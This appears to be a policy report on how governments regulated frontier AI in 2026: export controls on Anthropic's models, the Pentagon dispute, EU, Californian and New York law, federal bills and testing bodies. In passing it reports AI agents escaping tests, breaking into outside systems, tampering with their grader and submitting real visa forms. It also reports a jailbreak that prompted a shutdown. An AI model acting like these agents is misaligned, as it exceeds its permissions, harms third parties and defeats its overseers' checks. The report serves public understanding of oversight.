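On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 listed American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), everyone else still needed approval, and Fable remained restricted. Critics had objected in April when Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos Preview. The government was now making that decision, but it explained to the public no better than Anthropic had why one organisation qualified and another didn't.

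The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests from programmers. It also made some promises. It would:

- give government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them
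- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse
- provide research teams and computing power for joint work on security
- help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry

Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June gave Anthropic's commitments as the reason for lifting the controls, and that the department kept the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke those commitments or circumstances changed. The executive order had asked developers to provide early access voluntarily, but after 12 June Anthropic could not refuse without putting its main product at risk.

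Other labs drew the same lesson. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request, so it had no order to challenge. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the route in the executive order (S&P Global, 2026). The executive order still ruled out licensing, but a sensible company would now ask the government before releasing a model as capable as Mythos.

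### What the public never learned

The government never published its order of 12 June, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what tests the department had relied on and who ran them, whether other public models had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who in the administration would decide.

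Kessler answered only a little of this when he testified a month later. He said other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't have to, because the review requirement applies to licence applications and not to "is informed" letters. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised the alarm.

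An evaluation apparently existed, but nobody outside could judge it. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown, unless the government had secret evidence. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models a national security threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. That is a reason to single out Anthropic, but other labs couldn't use it as a standard for their own models.

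### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The government had tried to overrule Anthropic once before, over how the military could use its models. Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier lab to put a model on classified government networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

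The Pentagon made a serious argument that in a democracy, Congress, the courts and an elected president decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier that keeps a veto takes some of that decision for itself. Anthropic answered that no company has to sell its product for a purpose it considers unsafe. If the dispute had ended there, the Pentagon could have hired a different lab.

On 27 February 2026, Trump and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Four days later Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

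Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains why the results differed. One law concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that a company openly enforcing its contract terms did not fit that description, and set aside the designation made under that law. The other law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September two of the three judges on an appeals court in Washington held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. They accepted that Anthropic meant well, but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

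The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, disagreed, arguing that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The majority's reading is very broad, since every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests. The Defense Secretary must also find that removing a supplier is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough, but judges are reluctant to second-guess those findings.

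For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, but the ruling doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, complaining that the decision came first and the reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the court would probably agree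 to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Anthropic has had more protection in this dispute than it had in June. It could read the findings against it, and two courts examined them and published their reasons. But the Pentagon also got less than the government did in June. A state can stop a company from doing something much more easily than it can make the company build what the state wants. The government could make Anthropic switch off a model in an evening, but months of pressure didn't make the company drop its two exceptions.

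### What a state's other powers can reach

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the closest thing the US government has to a power to compel AI companies. It lets a president require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers'. In 2023, President Biden used the act's information-gathering powers in an executive order that made developers report on their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It is an open question whether a president could use the act to make a lab retrain a model without its restrictions, and nothing in the act clearly lets a president keep a model off the market.

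Emergency economic powers, which the United States mostly uses for sanctions, cover many dealings with foreigners. Sanctions on Russia already forbid some cloud services. But Congress excluded "informational materials" from those powers, and a model's answers may well fall under that exclusion.

| Power | American lab that keeps its weights | Model with published weights | Lab abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
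| Export control on models | Can cut off foreigners, if access is an export | Very little, because the rules exempt widely published software | Cannot stop it from releasing its own model |
| Chip controls | Little, since a sale at home isn't an export | Can slow the training of a successor, but not recall copies | The strongest lever, if other suppliers can't fill the gap |
| Procurement | Can take away government business and some contractors' business | Can forbid contractors to use the model | The same, which matters little to a lab with few American customers |
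| Defense Production Act | Can put government orders first and demand information | Cannot recall copies | Only its American operations |
| Emergency economic powers | Can restrict dealings with foreigners, except in informational materials | Probably little, for the same reason | Can cut it off from American banks and suppliers |
| Criminal law | Can punish a break-in afterwards | Can punish people who misuse the model | Usually needs another government to hand over the suspect |

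Criminal law is the only one of these powers that always gives the accused the right to a trial. In the June executive order, Trump told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law generally requires intent, so it applies much more clearly to a criminal who uses Fable to rob a bank than to a lab whose agents escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in July.

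Most of the powers listed don't work on a model whose weights have been published. Moonshot AI has published the weights of its Kimi models, and Kimi K2.7 passed the same test that got Fable into trouble. The Commerce Department could take Fable away from a hospital in Ohio, but it couldn't stop anyone from using a Chinese model they had already downloaded.

Chip controls can reach foreign labs, but they work slowly and only if the government enforces them. In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden administration's January rules on chips and model weights, and later allowed sales of high-end chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls for President George W. Bush, complained in CyberScoop's article that the bureau that stopped Fable was also allowing those chip sales.

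All this describes the United States, where the leading labs are. Hospitals and banks in France and Japan lost Fable on the same night as American ones, and the French and Japanese governments had no say. They could have banned Fable from their markets, but they couldn't order Anthropic to turn it back on. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that officials wanted to stop a model they considered unsafe, and that the wording affected foreigners most because export control was the only legal tool ready to use. This explanation is more persuasive than the claim by some Europeans that the shutdown was an American "kill switch".

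### The case for acting fast

That shortage of tools is part of the government's defence. Congress had passed no law that let an agency suspend a dangerous model, so officials who believed a model was dangerous could either stretch an old power or do nothing. Writing a new regulation normally takes months, and attackers could use a working jailbreak the same day. Officials also had a good reason not to publish the evidence at once, since people could learn how to use a jailbreak from a full description of it. The shutdown was also reversible, unlike a successful attack on a bank or a water company. If the government was wrong, customers lost a product for less than three weeks.

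This is a good argument for acting on the evening of 12 June, but it is weakened by the security risk of switching the models off. Defenders were using Mythos 5 to repair software. Amazon's jailbreak concerned the safeguards on Fable, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from those defenders for two weeks.

The need for speed also can't explain what officials did later. By 26 June they'd had two weeks to give Anthropic their evidence in writing, tell other labs what standard they were applying and invite an independent review of the decision. Under American aviation law, the Federal Aviation Administration can ground a type of aircraft immediately, but it has to find an unsafe condition and publish its directive, and the manufacturer can challenge it in court.

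Anthropic didn't deny that a government should be able to stop a model. Days before the order, Amodei had proposed letting officials block a model if outside testers found unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic asked for a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

The June order and the Pentagon dispute show that a strong state can stop or punish a leading lab when it wants to. The claim that governments have become powerless over AI companies is wrong, at least about the United States. But a government can use that power without known rules, evidence that others can examine, or an appeal that comes in time to matter. Anthropic had none of these protections when it lost Fable. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at Kessler's hearing, complained that the government was making major policy through private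 letters to individual companies.

Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether Anthropic lost its models because they were dangerous or because officials were angry with the company. Officials had been fighting Anthropic for months, one of them told Axios "They screwed us", and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But a grudge against Anthropic would not explain why the administration also held back OpenAI's model that month, although it did so with a request rather than an order.

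## What does the law now require of frontier AI companies?

When the Commerce Department took Fable offline in June 2026, it relied on export rules that were not written for AI models. The European Union, China and a few American states do have laws written for them. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so most of an American lab's specific duties come from the European Union, California and New York.

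Most of these laws identify frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and keep their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. China's rules have no computing threshold and apply to any generative AI service open to the public.

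| Regime | Who it covers | What they must disclose | Outside audit | Can an authority stop a release? | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for systemic risk | Technical documents, a public summary of training data, serious incidents | Not in the Act itself, but its Code of Practice asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions | No model needs approval first, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall one | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
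| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | A safety framework, a report with each new model, serious incidents within 15 days | No | No | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
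| China, interim measures on generative AI | Services open to the public in mainland China | A security assessment and details of the algorithm, to the regulator | No, but officials test the service | Yes, a company must register many public services before launch | Set by other laws, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for misuse of personal data | 15 August 2023 |

Illinois also has a law on frontier models, SB 315, which the table leaves out.

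### California and New York make companies keep their own rules

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The leading labs were already publishing such frameworks before the law required it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects the model's weights, and how it manages the risks of using the model internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

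California's SB 53 requires large AI labs to publish a framework for managing risk. They can't lower their risk of punishment by publishing nothing, as websites could in 2000 by having no privacy policy. A lab can still promise very little, because the law doesn't say how much risk is too much. It can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore drop its pledge to pause without breaking the law, as long as it explained the change in time.

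A fine of $1 million won't deter a frontier lab, since OpenAI's 2026 budget for computing power comes to roughly $1 million every ten minutes. The law's protection for whistleblowers may matter more, since employees are often the only people who know whether a company followed its framework.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's.

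### China checks before launch, mostly for content

China has the strictest check before release. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must assess the chatbot's security and register with the internet regulator, and in practice it can't open the service to the public until the regulator is satisfied. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model has to give acceptable answers at least 90 per cent of the time. A separate list contains questions the model should refuse, and it has to refuse at least 95 per cent of them.

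Many of those questions concern politics. China's regulator can block a model before launch, but the test it applies was designed mainly to control speech. The rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power, alongside more familiar bans on discrimination and violence. They don't apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research, so a Chinese lab could train a model with dangerous hacking skills and use it internally without registering it under these measures.

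### How the European code works

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties stayed in place when the EU amended its AI Act in July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or later.

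Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists these risks, which include help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), independent experts wrote the code after consulting many interested parties, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

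Meta must comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the Code. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies, while a company that hasn't signed must persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that its own methods are good enough. This makes the Code a form of co-regulation. The companies commented on the draft but did not write it, so they had less control over the text than the chemical industry had over Responsible Care.

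Companies have far more control over how much risk to accept. Under the Code's safety chapter, a company first identifies the systemic risks of its model. It then defines tiers for each risk, usually by what the model can do, such as helping a novice with one step of an attack or with all of it. The company decides which tiers are acceptable and what safeguards each one needs. If the model's risk is unacceptable by those criteria, the company must not go ahead until it has fixed the problem. The Code requires the company to justify its tiers and send its framework to the AI Office, but it doesn't set the tiers.

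The companies made a similar promise in Seoul in 2024, and they chose their own limits then too. But now, if the Commission evaluates a model and has serious, well-founded concerns, it can demand stronger safeguards even if the company thinks the risk is acceptable.

But the Commission needs to know what a model can do before it can disagree, and it gets most of its information from the companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

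The Act requires evaluations, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, but doesn't say that an outsider must carry them out. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, slightly overstated the requirement in November when she told Portuguese journalists that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to use outside experts, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported. The Code does ask for independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

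### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission couldn't punish anyone for ignoring the duties during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with worldwide turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion.

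A further regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure. Before fining a company, the Commission must formally open a case, let the company see the file and allow it to answer preliminary findings in writing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Anthropic got none of this from the Commerce Department in June. The European procedure would have been much fairer to the company, but it would have taken much longer than the evening the Department took.

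The Commission began by sending companies requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data, and asked how they complied with copyright law.

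Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which makes it less certain that a company had to answer. Nobody tested this. All the leading companies replied to the safety questions, Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations, a journalist asked the European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, on 11 September what the Commission could do. He said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

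OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily. The AI Office thought them inadequate and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel of 60 experts to discuss models that had escaped control.

On 6 November it sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed afterwards. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

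By late November the Commission had announced no stronger measure, such as a fine, an order to change a model or a recall, and the groups behind the open letter were still urging it to use the rest of its powers. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and European competition cases often take years. But a lab can release several models in the time such a case takes, so the Commission would have to work much faster than competition officials usually do to stop a dangerous one.

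Virkkunen said several American states were also investigating. New York can't enforce the RAISE Act until January. China's local regulators have gone further in one respect by ordering unregistered chatbots offline.

### The accident that may fall outside the rules

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the more basic question of whether the Act covers the incidents in the European inquiry at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this puts the whole episode beyond the Commission's reach.

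Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's entire life cycle. The research exemption supports the opposing view, because legislators wanted researchers to experiment without filling in forms, and a test inside a lab is the obvious example. But the Act also requires providers to guard against loss of control and to protect their models, and it would be odd for those duties to begin only when the model went on sale. The argument for exemption is also weaker if a company was testing a model that European customers could already use. No court has decided the question, and the Commission may prefer to avoid it by asking what the companies do about the models they have released.

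California's SB 53 has a similar weakness. It requires a report if a model escapes control and somebody dies or is injured, but nobody was killed or injured at Hugging Face. It also requires a report if a model deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that covers agents that slipped past network restrictions and tried to tamper with the system grading them. The law does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which New York's original bill and most earlier proposals emphasised less.

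These gaps all exist because legislators mostly pictured AI accidents as harming customers after a product launch, as with a car or a drug. The worst incidents of 2026 happened before launch, and the victims weren't customers.

### Washington tries to stop the states

The Trump administration has spent much of the past year trying to stop states from passing laws like SB 53. It first hoped Congress would do this through a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium.

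On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The main objection to the order is that a president has no authority to abolish state laws, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

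He is right about the order itself. Federal law overrides state law under the Constitution, but an executive order directing federal officials is not a law that Congress has passed. To override a state law, the government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission tried to establish such a conflict by proposing a policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's, which covered discrimination by AI systems, would be overridden wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Butler's group replied that the agency had no power to override the states either.

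But the administration can influence states without winning in court. Colorado replaced its law with a milder one in May, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Defying the White House doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia with voters, as he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June.

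The White House published a framework for federal legislation on 20 March, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Congress has not acted on the request.

### A floor or a ceiling

Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, can strengthen regulation or remove it, depending on a few words in the statute. Suppose Congress required labs to report serious incidents within 15 days and said nothing about audits. New York requires a report within 72 hours, and another state might require an annual audit. If the federal law is a floor, which states can exceed, labs have to meet all three requirements. If it is a ceiling, both state rules lapse, and labs everywhere have 15 days to report and don't have to be audited.

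A federal statute could also override state laws without replacing them. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have done this for ten years. Since Congress hasn't imposed any duties on frontier developers, companies would have been left with their voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord, and whatever the EU required.

The technology industry wants a single standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says states define AI products differently and sometimes make conflicting demands, which hurts small businesses most. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports his group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption by companies, and the estimate depends on the group's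 own assumptions about how much adoption would speed up.

The complaint that state AI laws form a patchwork is fair in general but much less convincing for frontier models. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and passed 131, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to hiring. The frontier model laws in California and New York, however, require nearly the same documents and apply only to a handful of large companies that can easily afford the legal costs.

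A federal floor can be hard to apply, because somebody must decide whether a state's law is more protective than the federal one. A state might demand faster reports but impose smaller fines, for example. Companies could then sue over each provision, and courts might take years to decide.

### The FRONTIER Act changes direction

The most important federal bill at first came close to barring states from going beyond federal rules, but has since moved towards setting a minimum that states can add to. It began in early June as a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would have overridden state rules for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Soon afterwards, 203 state legislators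 from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year override, warning that companies would use it to challenge state laws in court. Fiefia, one of the signatories, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The two members introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and require them to report incidents, assess safety continually and submit to independent audits. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

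Officials lacked that last power in June. It would cover models that a company is still developing or using internally, which the European Act does not clearly cover. To use it, the Secretary would have to find a defined kind of danger, whereas Howard Lutnick gave no reason in his letter to Anthropic.

In exchange, the bill as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning openness about risks, outside audits or incident reporting. These topics make up most of the state frontier laws. Other state laws would remain in force, including those that protect children or apply to businesses in general.

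This was a plausible bargain. Developers would have faced compulsory audits and a possible federal shutdown, neither of which California's law includes, and the states would have lost the right to go further. But it would have been a bad bargain if federal officials enforced the law weakly, because no state could have responded with stricter rules.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override state laws only where they are less protective than the federal one. Politico reported that it would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build more capable AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. By the end of November she hadn't published the full text.

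### A switch that might not have stopped the attack

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make sure that companies can turn their systems off. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year from other people's use of them.

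Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down such a system and report dangerous incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face started inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Excluding tests is sensible because labs shouldn't have to report every simulated disaster in a safety exercise, but Congress could limit the exclusion to tests that stay inside the company's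 own systems.

At the end of November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If he doesn't get one, the bill lapses and he has to introduce it again.

### What the elections changed

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure combines two different worries, and some of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills rather than runaway agents.

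The new majorities make a federal limit on how strict state AI laws can be much less likely. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, says he would reject such a limit, and he is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would leave stricter state laws in place. Democrats will also control the committees, so they can summon executives and demand documents even if no bill passes.

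Democrats can't pass a strict law by themselves. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. Trump has ruled out federal regulation, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each house. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both have Republican supporters, but Obernolte's hesitation suggests that some of them support federal duties only if the states give something up. Trump might sign a law that overrode state laws, but the new majority is least likely to send him that kind of law.

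Democrats disagree about how far AI regulation should go. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed in September to ban the release of superintelligence and to pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Their proposal would go well beyond any law now in force and would need far more Republican votes than the milder bills to survive a veto.

The states may act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Fiefia plans to bring his proposal back in Republican-controlled Utah. New York's law takes effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress meets. Members who want a federal ceiling will then have to argue for removing rules that two large states already have, instead of preventing future ones.

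## Do governments know enough, and are they independent enough, to regulate?

The FRONTIER Act would let the US Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Secretary would first have to find out about the risk. Officials currently learn most of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them. Officials would also need to be independent enough to act against companies whose investment their governments want.

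### Testing on a small budget

The American government's testing centre was called CAISI when it tested Fable's safeguards in June, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, which averages more than CAISSI's annual budget every two hours. Much of that compute serves customers rather than research, but even one percent of the budget would be fifty times CAISSI's.

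| Public body | Resources | What it can demand from a lab |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, United States | $10 million a year | Nothing, since labs take part voluntarily |
| AI Security Institute, United Kingdom | About $80 million a year, going by the American comparison | Nothing, for the same reason |
| AI Office, European Union | More than 140 staff planned in 2024, for all its work on AI | Documents, access to models and changes to them, with fines for refusing |

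The British institute has far more money than CAISSI, but a lab can turn it away without breaking any law.

CAISSI has also lacked steady leadership. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now also runs the centre. CAISSI has stopped publishing its findings, and in August Congress began asking why. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give it more money and support.

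The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results. They can buy the cars from a dealer without asking the manufacturer. A testing institute can likewise buy access to a released model, but it needs the lab's permission to test the model before release or with its safeguards off.

### What a tester can and can't see

In a typical test, the institute's staff set the model tasks, such as finding a way into a simulated computer network, and record how far it gets. Britain's institute used such tests in April to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. The tests confirmed an advance in hacking ability, but the simulated networks had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't say for sure whether the model could break into well-defended ones. By the end of 2025 the institute had also found ways round the safeguards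 of every model it had tested, though this took its experts hours for some newer models, compared with minutes for earlier ones. A public institute with enough skilled staff can therefore assess models for itself, provided the lab gives it access.

Agents are harder to test because they can reach the correct result and still make a bad mistake along the way. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent testing, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods checked only whether it had booked the right flight. To find out whether it did anything harmful while booking, a tester has to read every step it took, and no standard process for this exists yet.

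Even a very good test of a finished model doesn't show how the lab trained it, what it does on the lab's own computers, or what went wrong during the lab's own tests. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Anthropic already had the evidence in its files, but no public body had a copy to search.

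### Who told whom

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form during testing. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department site and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had never compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, and told the public in October.

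OpenAI took from May until July to understand what its own agents were doing. In September it published a framework for reporting such behaviour and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Later disclosures included a hack of an Australian government website. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says that labs often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them.

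A lab may delay reporting an incident because it hopes nobody will notice, because its lawyers want to check the facts, or because it doesn't yet understand what happened. New York's 72-hour deadline can help with the first two but does little about the third, which was OpenAI's problem between May and July. An inspector with access to the network records might have noticed the incident sooner, although OpenAI's own engineers had those records and missed it.

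American agencies have at least begun to define what a lab should report. On 16 October CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for labs. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and gets past its operator's limits. Ordinary cybersecurity rules treat a computer system as the victim of an attack, but in a control incident the AI system is the source. The definition also covers harm outside computing, such as an unauthorised payment, and near misses have a separate category. If labs adopted the definition, outsiders could compare their records, which they can't do now. But no lab has to adopt it, and each would still judge for itself which of its agents' actions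 were significant.

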